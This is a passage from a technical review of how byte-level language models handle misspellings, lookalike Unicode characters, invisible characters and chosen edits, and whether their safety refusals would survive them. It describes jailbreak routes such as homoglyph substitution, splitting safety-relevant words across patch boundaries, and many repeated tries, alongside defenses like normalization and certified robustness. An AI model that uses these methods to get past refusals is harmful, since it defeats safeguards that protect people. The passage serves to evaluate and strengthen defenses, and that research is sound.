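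In their scratchpad experiments, Zheng and colleagues let the main network take extra, temporary steps inside a patch. This narrowed the differences between four rules for placing patch boundaries. A model with fixed 16-byte patches improved from 48.0% to 54.2% on eight benchmarks, about the same as a flat byte model's 54.1%. They conclude that patch-based models may be limited more by too little computation than by badly placed boundaries.

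But a model can have a good average score and still fail at a few important positions. Vera Zúñiga rebuilt the scratchpad method in a very small model and tested it on the final answers to math problems. Extra steps at high-entropy positions were no better than extra steps at random positions (5.6% against 5.9% correct), while extra steps at the start of answers raised accuracy to 38.1%. So good benchmark scores with imperfect boundaries don't guarantee that refusals would survive.

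The encoder's access to letters also has limits. Refusals in subword models fail in the late layers. In a patch-based model, the corresponding layers are probably in the main network, which receives only one vector per patch. If a typo splits a word between two patches, the main network has to combine the pieces, as a subword model does. BLT's encoder also looks up a learned vector for every run of three to eight bytes. A wrong letter in the middle of a text belongs to 33 such runs, so it changes up to 33 of these vectors in addition to the byte's own vector. The input still changes less than it would if its tokens changed.

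Boundary rules could therefore be a new point of attack. Someone who knows the rule could choose punctuation or spacing that splits a safety-relevant word in an unfamiliar place. This is an inference, as there appears to be no published test of it. Vera Zúñiga's method would suit such a test because it can move the boundaries in a safety-trained model without changing any letters of the request, so any change in refusals would be due to the boundaries alone.

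Altered text might also take more computation and memory to process. Apparently no one has published a count of the extra patches that misspelled English produces, but under SpaceByte's rule, a message with a full stop after every letter needs one step of the main network per letter. Hwang and colleagues warn that H-Net's memory use varies with the text, and that a batch with too many patches could exceed the memory available.

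## Lookalike characters and edits chosen by an adversary

Even with byte input, text that looks ordinary on screen can contain unexpected bytes, because Unicode has many characters that look alike or are invisible. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also choose which edits to make and keep trying. The experiments on typos and capitals instead measured average performance on alterations not aimed at a particular model.

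### One visible text, several byte strings

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, treats letters from different alphabets as different characters even when they look identical. In UTF-8, the Latin "a" is the byte 61, and the Cyrillic "а" is the two bytes D0 B0. They share no bytes, so nothing in a byte-level model's input indicates that they look the same. The model can learn that they look alike only from text in which people have mixed them up.

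Some letters can also be encoded in two ways. The "é" in "café" can be one character (bytes C3 A9) or an ordinary "e" followed by an accent character that the screen draws on top of it (bytes 65 CC 81). Both are correct, and the software that produced a text usually determines which one it contains.

Unicode also includes bold, circled and other decorative versions of the alphabet, which people use on websites that don't offer formatting. A bold "a" from the mathematical set takes four bytes, F0 9D 90 9A. Zero-width characters, such as the zero-width space (the three bytes E2 80 8B), take up no space on screen, so they can sit invisibly in the middle of a word.

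The effect on a byte-level model depends on how many letters change. If a Cyrillic "о" replaces the second "o" in "doctor", the bytes become 64 6F 63 74 D0 BE 72. Five of the original six bytes remain, as they would if a typist hit one wrong key. If Unicode bold characters replace all six letters, the word becomes 24 bytes, none of which occurs in the normal spelling.

Subword models receive almost the same input in that case. Few vocabularies have tokens for bold letters, so a tokenizer with byte fallback replaces each letter with tokens for its individual bytes. The model then processes up to 24 byte tokens in the same order as a flat byte model. Some tokenizers merge common runs of these bytes, but neither kind of model receives anything that resembles "doctor".

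Unicode numbers bold letters in alphabetical order, so the last byte of each is the ordinary letter's byte plus 39 in hexadecimal. A byte-level model could learn this pattern the way it learns capitals, though training text presumably contains far fewer bold letters than capitals. A subword model that receives the same bytes could learn it too.

TokSuite includes tests of lookalike letters in English and of zero-width characters in Farsi and Chinese. For lookalikes, Altıntaş and colleagues measured a drop of 0.06 for the byte-level model, 0.12 for Llama-3.2 and 0.11 on average. Three subword tokenizers had slightly smaller drops than the byte-level model, with 0.03 for Phi-3 and XGLM (a multilingual model) and 0.05 for Comma. One or two questions can account for differences this small, so the test can't show whether bytes help.

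The byte-level model's drop for zero-width characters was 0.32 in Farsi, compared with an average of 0.24. A plausible explanation is that written Farsi uses these characters to control whether neighbouring letters join, so a misplaced one can disrupt both the joining of letters and the spacing of words. In Chinese the drop was −0.11, meaning the model answered more questions correctly with the invisible characters than without them, probably by chance.

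### What normalization can repair

Software can remove some of this variety by converting the text to a standard form before the model reads it. Two common forms are NFC, which combines a letter and a separate accent into one character where possible, and NFKC, which also replaces styled characters with plain ones.

| Character | Bytes | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | 61 | 61 | 61 |
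| Cyrillic а | D0 B0 | D0 B0 | D0 B0 |
| é as one character | C3 A9 | C3 A9 | C3 A9 |
| e with a separate accent | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 | C3 A9 |
| Mathematical bold a | F0 9D 90 9A | F0 9D 90 9A | 61 |
| Superscript 2 | C2 B2 | C2 B2 | 32 (an ordinary 2) |
| Zero-width space | E2 80 8B | E2 80 8B | E2 80 8B |

NFKC normalization works well on styled text. XGLM's tokenizer applies it, and the TokSuite model with that tokenizer had a drop of 0.11 on styled text, compared with 0.53 for the byte-level model. But NFKC leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode defines it as a different letter, not a variant of the Latin one. So normalization can't explain the XGLM model's small drop on lookalikes, and the model with Phi-3's tokenizer, which doesn't normalize text, had the same drop.

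NFKC removes some meaningful distinctions. For example, it turns "5²", which is 25, into "52". Altıntaş and colleagues also point out that XGLM's tokenizer can't faithfully represent or generate styled text. Zero-width characters need a separate rule, and the XGLM and mBERT tokenizers have one that converts or removes them. But removing them all would alter correctly written Farsi.

Lookalikes from other alphabets are harder to deal with. A filter that changed every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a" would corrupt Russian. If it changed only words that mix alphabets, it would miss words made entirely of lookalikes. The Russian word for litter, "сор", looks exactly like the English word "cop", and only the surrounding text shows which the writer meant.

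Normalization happens before tokens or bytes reach the network, so a developer can add it to either kind of model. Ten of TokSuite's 14 tokenizers, including the byte-level one, do no normalization. For styled text, adding NFKC would probably help far more than replacing the tokenizer. Like retokenizing, normalization protects a model only if its provider controls the software around it.

### Random errors and chosen edits

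Let c(x) be 1 if a model responds correctly to a text x and 0 if it doesn't. For a harmful request, the correct response is a refusal. The studies of noise estimate

average robustness = the average of c(x′) over requests x and random alterations x′ of each request.

For someone who chooses the edits, the relevant quantity is

worst-case robustness at distance k = the average over requests x of the smallest c(x′) among all texts x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k.

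Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. "Doctro" is at distance 2 from "doctor", because swapping two letters counts as two replacements. A request counts toward the worst-case figure only if the model responds correctly to every text within k edits of it.

The two measures can differ greatly. With the 95 printable characters of basic English text, a 100-character request has about 19,000 neighbours at distance 1 and roughly 180 million at distance 2. Suppose a model refuses the original request and all but two of the 19,000. A random edit then preserves the refusal 99.99% of the time, but the worst-case score for this request is 0.

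Reading bytes doesn't reduce the number of altered texts an adversary can choose from, because people edit characters whichever model they use. It does limit how much of the input each edit changes, since a UTF-8 character has at most four bytes, and inserting, deleting or replacing one takes at most four byte edits. In a model that reads tokens, the number of tokens that change depends on the vocabulary and the surrounding text. But even a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, as it should when "week" becomes "weak".

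Early research on machine translation showed that reading text as characters does not in itself protect a model from misspellings or deliberate edits. Belinkov and Bisk (2018) showed in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* that translation models, including character-level ones, failed on moderately misspelled text that people could read easily. The same year, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that edits did considerably more damage to a character-level translation model when they were chosen with access to the model's internals than when they were chosen without it.

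Later systems handle random errors much better, although they read subword tokens. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped two neighbouring characters in 10 to 100% of the words in a text and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. From the results they estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained a swap. These are the figures for English to French:

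| System | Parameters | Score on clean text | Points lost if every word has a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 88.8 | 4.5 |

The four systems are almost equally good on clean text, and none of the three open ones was built with a method specifically meant to make it robust. Size doesn't fully explain the improvement. M2M, another multilingual system, has 1.2 billion parameters and degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size did almost as well as the one in the table.

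The Korean results bear on the case for bytes because they suggest that keeping the input similar may not preserve translation quality. After a swap in every word, Tower's tokenizer kept much more of the original token sequence than NLLB's did (an overlap score of 50 against 28, where 100 is identical). Yet Tower lost slightly more quality when translating from Korean into English, 26 points compared with 23. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint, but it agrees with the older finding that a small change in input does not guarantee a small change in output.

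Peters and Martins measured only random errors, so their results don't show that worst-case robustness has improved as much as robustness to random errors. Subword chat models understand most random typos, but Li and colleagues still found edits that reversed the start of most refusals. No one appears to have run a similar search on a safety-trained byte-level model, and such a model's average results on noisy text can't substitute for one.

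### Guarantees within an edit distance

A search may fail to find a harmful edit even when one exists. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no edit up to a certain distance changes a model's decision. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides this guarantee for small text classifiers that read individual characters.

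The guarantee is based on the classifier's margin g, which is the score of the category it chose minus the score of the runner-up. Suppose one can prove that a single edit never changes this margin by more than G. After k edits the margin is at least g − kG, and as long as that is positive, the classifier's choice stays the same. This gives

certified radius = g / G, rounded down.

For example, if the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, but a third could reverse the choice.

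To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate how much each stage of the network can amplify a difference in its input, then multiply the results. The first factor depends on the lengths of the character vectors and the distances between them. The second depends on the weights of the convolutional layer, which processes short overlapping stretches of text. The last depends on how far the final weights for the two categories differ. During training they divide each stage by its factor, which keeps G at 1 or below. Checking a text then takes one run of the classifier.

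They tested the method on AG-News, a dataset of news articles to be sorted into four topics. The table shows the percentage of articles their most accurate classifier classified correctly.

| | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 74.8 | | |
| Most damaging edits that a search found | | 62.2 | 46.5 |
| All possible edits checked | | 62.1 | too slow to compute |
| Certified | | 38.8 | 13.9 |

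For one edit, the researchers could run the classifier on every possible altered text, up to 85,686 for a single article, so the worst-case accuracy of 62.1% is exact. The search came very close to this figure. A single well-chosen edit to each article lowered the accuracy of this character-level classifier by almost 13 points. The certificate guarantees only 38.8% because it compounds the worst cases from every stage, and there may be no edit that produces all of them at once. For two edits, the worst-case accuracy is between 13.9% and 46.5%.

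Even these modest guarantees greatly reduced accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film reviews that a classifier labels as positive or negative, ordinary training gave 87.2% accuracy and a G of about 129, too large to certify any of the reviews. Limiting G to 1 made it possible to certify 7.2% of them but reduced accuracy to 66.6%.

The classifiers are also tiny, with a single convolutional layer. For AG-News, that layer contains about 150,000 weights, so TokSuite's models are several thousand times larger. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say their method doesn't yet extend to language models because nobody has a suitable limit on how much a tokenizer amplifies an edit, and because a transformer has no finite G unless developers modify it. They add that transformers without a tokenizer have done badly on some character-level tasks.

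A flat byte model would remove the tokenizer from this list but would still be a transformer. A patch-based model may still have a problem like the tokenizer's, since a small edit can suddenly move a patch boundary. Byte input therefore makes a proof somewhat easier to set up but doesn't solve the hardest part.

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for larger models because it doesn't depend on their internals. It runs a classifier on many copies of a text, each with random tokens deleted, and takes a vote. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, and reports that the convolutional approach has much lower accuracy and weaker guarantees.

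Its logic is easiest to see when someone adds r tokens to a text. Let p be the chance that the method deletes any given token. With probability p^r it deletes all the added tokens, and what remains is a random selection from the original text. If the right category won a share μ of the votes on the original, then

share of votes on the altered text ≥ p^r × μ.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.98, six added tokens leave a share of at least 0.53 × 0.98 = 0.52, which is still a majority. Seven leave only 0.47, so the guarantee covers at most six added tokens. A larger p extends the guarantee but leaves less text to classify. Longer texts can lose more and still be classified, so Huang and colleagues increase the deletion rate with length, which raised the average certified distance by over 50%.

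The guarantees still cover only a few edits. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, applied smoothing to a RoBERTa classifier on AG-News and certified correct answers for 84.7% of articles against one inserted token, 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five. Smoothing typically takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input. They also offer a check that takes only one run for the certification step. It certified 66.3% of articles against one token, and its guarantee allows wrong approvals for up to 5% of inputs on average.

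Zargarbashi and colleagues count edits in tokens, so their distances aren't comparable with distances counted in characters. Changing "doctor" to "doctro" takes two token edits in GPT-2's vocabulary and three in Llama 3.2's. Counting in bytes would match what people type more closely, but smoothing would probably work badly on bytes. Deleting nine tokens in ten from a news article may leave enough words to indicate the topic, while deleting nine letters in ten leaves hardly any words. Even deleting whole words may make a harmful request difficult to recognize, since the harm can depend on how a few words fit together.

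A more basic difficulty with certifying refusals is that edit distance is only a stand-in for preserved meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a comb?" differ by one letter. A model that correctly refuses the first and answers the second can't have a valid certificate for either, even at distance 1. A guarantee covering every text near a harmful request would require the model to refuse the harmless ones too. Certifying larger distances wouldn't solve this, because a useful guarantee would need a definition of which edits preserve the meaning.

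### What repeated tries do to a low failure rate

A person can also send many altered versions of a request and needs only one of them to work. If each try has the same chance f of getting a harmful answer, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

A model that fails 2% of the time is then 87% likely to fail at least once in 100 tries. Halving the failure rate to 1% lowers this only to 63%, and 200 tries bring it back to 87%. If byte input halved the failure rate, half as many requests with accidental typos would get the wrong response, but someone determined to get an answer would need about twice as many tries.

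This calculation usually gives too high a figure, because some requests fail more often than others. The last row of the table has the same 2% average as the first, but half of its requests fail on 3.9% of tries and the other half on 0.1%.

| Chance of failure per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1% for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
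| 3.9% for half, 0.1% for half | 2% | 17% | 54% | 82% |

In the mixed case, nearly all of the easier requests have succeeded after 100 tries, so further successes must come mostly from the resistant ones. The model in the last row does worse than the one in the second row on a single try but better over 100.

Earlier studies had concluded that success over repeated tries follows a power law, in which the share of requests still unsuccessful shrinks by the same factor each time the number of tries doubles. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (September 2026) found that the factor grew with each doubling. A statistical model that gives each request its own level of resistance predicted this well. When fitted to results from up to 100 tries, it predicted results for 10,000 tries more accurately than a power law did. At very high numbers of tries, the success curve depends on the single hardest request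 in the test set, so part of its shape comes from the choice of test requests and not from the language model.

These results come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that all read subword tokens. Most of the experiments added random noise to the token vectors instead of changing the spelling, although a smaller test with altered characters showed the same general pattern. Biroli found that the pattern held under two automatic judges, but the absolute rates are much less certain. On the same replies, one judge marked 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's unsafe labels and 79% of the second's.

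A comparison between byte-level and subword models should therefore count how many harmful requests each model still refuses after 1, 10 and 100 altered versions of each request. Two models with the same failure rate on a single try could refuse very different numbers of requests after 100 tries, depending on whether their failures are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few.

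## What happens to safety training in a byte-level model

Nobody appears to have measured and published how often a safety-trained byte-level model refuses harmful requests, in clean or altered text. But some byte-level models have had safety training, and others could acquire it from a subword model. The effect of misspellings on refusals probably depends on how the model learned to refuse, so the existing models provide some indirect evidence.

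### What exists

Searches found no refusal or jailbreak tests on the best-known byte-level models. BLT, H-Net and Bolmo are base models, so they have no refusals to test. Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on noisy text, spelling, pronunciation and translation, and Minixhofer and colleagues tested Bolmo on character tasks, code, math and question answering.

Byte-level chat models also exist. In *EvaByte*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues describe a flat byte model with 6.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on examples from three public collections. One of these, Tulu 3, includes refusals of harmful requests, so the chat version may have learned to refuse some. The announcement doesn't mention any test of whether it does.

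The German company Aleph Alpha has done more safety training. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes its patch-based byte models, which have up to 70 billion parameters and run the main network once per word. The company fine-tuned them on about 2 million examples, then trained the smaller models with DPO on preference pairs filtered for helpfulness and safety. One aim was to reduce unnecessary refusals.

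The model card, Aleph Alpha's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, more cautiously describes the DPO training as being for safety only "in parts". Its results tables list one score under safety, for Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns and does not measure refusals. The DPO model scored 56.8%, compared with 63.9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Model | Where its refusals would come from | Refusal tests found |
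|---|---|---|
| BLT, H-Net | No safety training | None |
| Bolmo | Weight changes copied from a post-trained subword model | None |
| EvaByte, chat version | Fine-tuning on bytes | None |
| Aleph Alpha's chat models | Fine-tuning and DPO on bytes | None (one bias test) |
| 27-billion-parameter Qwen conversion | The original model's own post-training | None |

Aleph Alpha's converted models started from the base version of Llama 3.1, so they learned whatever refusals they have while training on bytes. That makes them the best available models for a first test. But comparing them with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would not isolate the effect of bytes, because Meta used different post-training data.

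A more controlled experiment would give the same safety training to a matched byte-level model and BPE model. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) provides such a pair. Its patch-based byte model and its BPE model were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same number of bytes per step. However, the models have only 350 million parameters, and with only one pair, chance differences between training runs could still explain the result.

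### Two opposed predictions

The optimistic prediction is that refusals carry over to altered text. Two spellings of a word share most of their bytes, so the model's internal states for them may also be similar. If they are, a model that learned to refuse a request in its clean spelling should also refuse the altered version.

The pessimistic prediction comes from mismatched generalization, an explanation of jailbreaks that Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023. Pretraining teaches a model to handle a much wider range of text than safety training covers, so the model can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. Their best-known example was Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models had learned to read it, but their safety training apparently hadn't included it. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful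 Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) extended this research to encrypted text.

A byte-level model that reads altered text better would be able to act on more of it. If developers used public datasets like those in which Li and colleagues found no deliberately fragmented prompts, the model's safety training would still cover only clean text. The model could then understand more harmful requests in altered text without refusing more of them.

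A little arithmetic shows when each prediction would matter. Let u be the share of altered harmful requests that a model understands, and r the share of those that it refuses. If it can give harmful answers only to requests it understands, then

harmful answers = u × (1 − r).

The table applies this to 100 altered requests, with invented numbers.

| Model | Understood | Refused | Answered harmfully |
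|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Byte-level, refusals carry over well | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Byte-level, same refusal rate as subword | 90 | 60 | 30 |

In the last row, the byte-level model refuses more requests than the subword model but also gives more harmful answers. To give fewer, it would have to refuse at least 78% of the requests it understands, compared with 67% for the subword model.

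The pessimistic prediction is much weaker when the subword model already understands nearly everything. If u rises from 0.95 to 1 and r stays at 67%, harmful answers increase only from about 32 to 33 per 100. Llama-3-8B was in roughly this position with Aswal and Jaiswal's respellings. Better comprehension adds more risk for small models and heavily altered text.

Subword models offer a partial precedent for behaviour carrying over to unfamiliar input. Zheng and colleagues' study of unusual segmentations found that, during supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models became able to answer prompts split into single characters, even though that training used ordinary tokenization. The habit of answering fluently evidently spread to a kind of input absent from the training examples. The experiments with adversarial tokenization showed that refusals, which models also begin to learn at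 that stage, spread less reliably.

### How much better byte-level models handle spelling

The pessimistic prediction assumes that byte-level models can do more with letters than subword models. Researchers often test this with CUTE, a set of English exercises such as spelling out a word, inserting a letter, or choosing which of two words is spelled more like a third. EXECUTE extends the exercises to other languages. Minixhofer and colleagues report these scores:

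| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B (subword) | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, trained further on Bolmo's data | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo 7B | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Aleph Alpha 7B | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| BLT 7B | 52.3 | 46.3 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | 50.8 | 43.8 |

Bolmo beat the Olmo 3 model it came from by almost 22 points on CUTE. Most of this improvement came from the training data, which included about 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises on words not in the test. Olmo 3 gained 16 points when trained on the same data without being converted. The conversion can account for only the remaining 5.7 points, and for 2.4 points on EXECUTE. The three byte-level models that did not come from Olmo scored below the original Olmo 3 on both tests, so reading bytes doesn't guarantee skill with letters. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 had probably seen much more text than those models, which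 may have compensated for its tokenizer.

The spelling exercises made up only about 0.04% of the training data and were all in English, but they also improved scores in other languages. A little practice with letters evidently generalizes, which is encouraging for attempts to repair refusals with altered examples. However, the exercises helped the subword model almost as much, and solving them is a different skill from recognizing a harmful word.

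A second comparison comes from *One Byte, One Token*, in which Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a larger subword chat model, Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion parameters), into a flat byte model. Qwen can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, a step its developers call thinking.

| Test | Original | Byte-level version |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, without thinking | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| CUTE, with thinking | 89.4 | 91.2 |
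| EXECUTE in English, without thinking | 76.0 | 83.2 |
| EXECUTE in Chinese, without thinking | 81.6 | 93.9 |

The gains were in tasks that involve single letters. When the models answered without thinking, accuracy at replacing a letter throughout a word rose from 37% to 71%, and accuracy at judging which words have similar spellings rose from 68% to 85%. Both models could spell out a word perfectly. No version of the original model received the same further training, so some of the improvement may come from the training data, as it did for Bolmo.

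Reasoning before answering almost removed the difference between the two models on CUTE, because the subword model could work through a word letter by letter. So the byte-level version's advantage on altered text is mostly that it can act on the text without reasoning first. A subword model that reasons at length can decode much the same text, and its developers already face the problem that a model can understand an altered harmful request but fail to refuse it.

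### Copying post-training into a converted model

A developer who converts a subword model would like to keep its post-training, including its refusals. Minixhofer and colleagues tried copying it across with task arithmetic, a method that treats the effect of training as a set of changes to a model's weights. For every weight in the main network,

new weight = Bolmo weight + (post-trained Olmo 3 weight − base Olmo 3 weight).

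Suppose post-training changed one of Olmo 3's weights from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.48 in Bolmo. The method adds the 0.03 difference to Bolmo's weight, making it 0.51. This works without any training because Bolmo's main network has the same layers as Olmo 3 and started with identical weights.

The experiment used a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions. The test was IFEval, which gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length for the answer.

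| Model | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Base Olmo 3 | 35.4% |
| Post-trained Olmo 3 | 66.9% |
| Bolmo | 31.1% |
| Bolmo with the weight changes added | 67.4% |

Bolmo followed instructions about as well as the post-trained Olmo 3 without being trained to. Refusals might transfer in the same way. The late layers, where refusals seem to fail, are in Bolmo's main network, which receives the weight changes.

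However, Bolmo's encoder and decoder have no counterparts in Olmo 3, so they stay as they were before post-training. The method therefore works only if the post-trained layers are still compatible with the base model's input and output. To test this, Minixhofer and colleagues put the base models' token vectors back into a range of post-trained models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Many hardly changed, especially those trained purely with reinforcement learning, but some got noticeably worse. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) warns that compatibility "is not guaranteed for every model family". Developers usually teach refusals through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so refusals may not transfer as well as instruction-following did.

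If the copying succeeds, it could transfer the weakness to misspellings along with the refusals. The late layers would have learned to refuse from subword input, and Bolmo's conversion imitates that input. In the first stage, Minixhofer and colleagues train the encoder so that its output, after four layers of the main network, matches what the original token vectors would have produced. When the training text contains "doctro", the encoder learns to reproduce the effect of the subword fragments the original tokenizer would have split it into. The second stage trains the whole model on ordinary text and may weaken this imitation, but nothing in it specifically teaches the model to treat "doctro" and "doctor" alike.

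So Bolmo with copied refusals would be a poor test of the optimistic prediction. If its refusals failed on misspelled text, it could be because the model still behaves like a subword model.

### Converting a model that already refuses

Zhang and colleagues started from the finished chat model, so their byte-level version began with that model's post-training. Qwen's vocabulary already included all 256 single bytes. They deleted nearly all the other entries, which reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, and left the remaining weights unchanged. The model could receive any text as bytes, but at first it processed them poorly because its training had rarely included ordinary words spelled out that way.

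Further training fixed this in two stages. The first used dictionaries of Chinese characters and words, along with some dialogue, to teach the model how bytes form characters. The second added Wikipedia articles. The model's predictions of English text returned to the original model's level within about 100 training steps, while its predictions of Chinese took almost the entire run. The speed of the English recovery suggests that the model mainly had to relearn how to assemble bytes into words and could reuse most of its later processing. If so, its refusals may have survived in the later layers, and they may still depend on clean text.

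Zhang and colleagues tried to preserve the model's behaviour by having the original Qwen write all the training dialogue, including the dictionary conversations. The training error counted only Qwen's turns. In earlier pilot experiments, a model trained on its own current outputs kept its 49% accuracy on a test, whereas four recipes that included material from other sources lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points.

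This method would preserve refusals well if the original model answered a set of harmful requests, mostly with refusals, and the byte-level version learned to reproduce those answers. The dialogues actually used in training were character entries, word entries, general conversations and coding sessions, none of them specifically about safety. General conversations made up only about 3% of the bytes that counted towards the training error, and most of Qwen's turns in them were steps in tasks that involved software tools. The training therefore probably included few refusals.

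### What changed by accident

Several of the model's other behaviours did change, which gives some idea of how securely a conversion preserves post-training.

Without thinking, the byte-level version scored between 4 and 6 points lower than the original on IFEval, depending on how strictly the test counts. On the strictest measure, the score fell from 81.9% to 76.2%. With thinking, the byte-level version scored 88.2% and the original scored 87.8%. The byte-level model apparently kept its ability to follow instructions but used it less reliably when it had to answer at once. A refusal usually begins in the first few words, so refusals could also become less reliable, particularly when the model doesn't think first.

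After they began using the model, Zhang and colleagues also found that it ignored a style guide in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Many developers also put safety rules there. But without the same test on the original Qwen, it isn't clear that the conversion caused this.

The largest change was in languages other than Chinese and English, the only two in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 languages with three short tasks in each: copying a sentence, translating one, and answering a question about a capital city. They counted the model as having kept a language if its translation and answer were in the right script and it did not get stuck repeating text in either.

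| | Original | Byte-level version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied exactly, without thinking | 22 | 22 |
| Languages kept, without thinking | 21 | 11 |
| Languages kept, with thinking | 22 | 13 |

The byte-level version could copy every sentence perfectly but could no longer write properly in about half of the languages. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". This is a rough check, with only three tasks per language, but the drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. A conversion can therefore leave a model able to read and reproduce text while damaging a behaviour that the training data didn't cover. If refusals were damaged in the same way, ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it.

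The model's refusals might also survive conversion better than the languages it lost. It kept most of its ability in math and code, and its refusals in English and Chinese would at least be in languages included in the conversion training. None of these results measures refusals, so they are a reason to retest a converted model's safety, not evidence that it has become unsafe.

Repairing a behaviour afterwards can cause new problems. The byte-level version repeated itself a lot, and Zhang and colleagues tried to train this out with DPO. The share of bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on a set of 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. With an extra round of fine-tuning on the model's own good answers before DPO, accuracy was 92.7%. In a later round the share of bad samples fell to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped thinking. Some attempts to repair refusals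 in subword models ended in a similar shortcut.

### Writing a refusal one byte at a time

Byte-level models also write in bytes, which changes how a refusal begins. At each step, a language model calculates probabilities for the next unit of text, and the software picks one. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "I can't help with that." into seven tokens, but the sentence is 23 bytes long. On average, English text takes about four times as many steps in bytes as in tokens.

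More steps do not automatically make a refusal less likely. The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, for example

P(Sorry) = P(S) × P(o after S) × P(r after So) × P(r after Sor) × P(y after Sorr).

A byte-level model and a subword model refuse equally often if they give the same probabilities to complete replies and the software samples from those probabilities without adjusting them. The byte-level model takes more steps to write each reply, but most bytes after the first few in a word are almost certain, so the extra steps add little risk.

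Byte-level and subword models can give different results under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely next unit. Suppose a reply begins with "I" (as in "I can't help") 40% of the time, "Sure" 35% of the time and "Sorry" 25% of the time. A subword model with a token for each word picks "I" and refuses. In a byte-level model, "S" has a probability of 60% because both "Sure" and "Sorry" start with it. The software picks "S", then "u" because "Sure" is more likely than "Sorry", and the model complies.

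The opposite can happen too. If the probabilities are 40% for "Here", 35% for "Sorry" and 25% for "Sure", the subword model complies and the byte-level model refuses. In both cases, the difference comes from the decoding method, not from anything the model learned about harm. Sampling at a low temperature, a common setting that favours likely choices, has a similar but milder effect. A comparison of refusals should therefore include sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unadjusted.

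Researchers would also have to adapt Liu and colleagues' measure F, which compares the scores of possible first tokens. "Sorry" and "Sure" begin with the same byte, so a byte-level model's scores for the first byte cannot distinguish them. The adapted measure would have to compare the probabilities of whole opening words.

Byte-level models also make small errors in their output that subword models rarely make. Zhang and colleagues saw a multiplication sign turn into a different symbol because the software sampled one wrong byte. The EvaByte team published code in which a partly trained model wrote "numbirs" for "numbers". Such an error in a refusal would seldom make the reply harmful, but it could cause a program that searches for standard refusal phrases to miss the refusal.

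Another problem is that some replies never finish. On two of the CUTE tasks, the converted Qwen reached the length limit before it finished reasoning in 43 and 53 of 100 attempts, compared with 36 and 33 for the original. If this happened with a harmful request, there would be no answer, and a test would need a rule for scoring these cases.

### How to score the answers

The choice of judge can determine the outcome of such a test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied eight kinds of attack to Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways:

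- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success for the attacker if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score, based on examples that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- A larger model, Qwen3-30B, follows the written criteria of StrongREJECT, an existing scoring method.

StrongREJECT asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is, with the last two on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

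score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,

where refusal is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 if it doesn't. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A vague reply fails under this rule even if it contains no refusal.

The methods disagreed enormously about some attacks:

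| Test | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests translated into rare languages, average of three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
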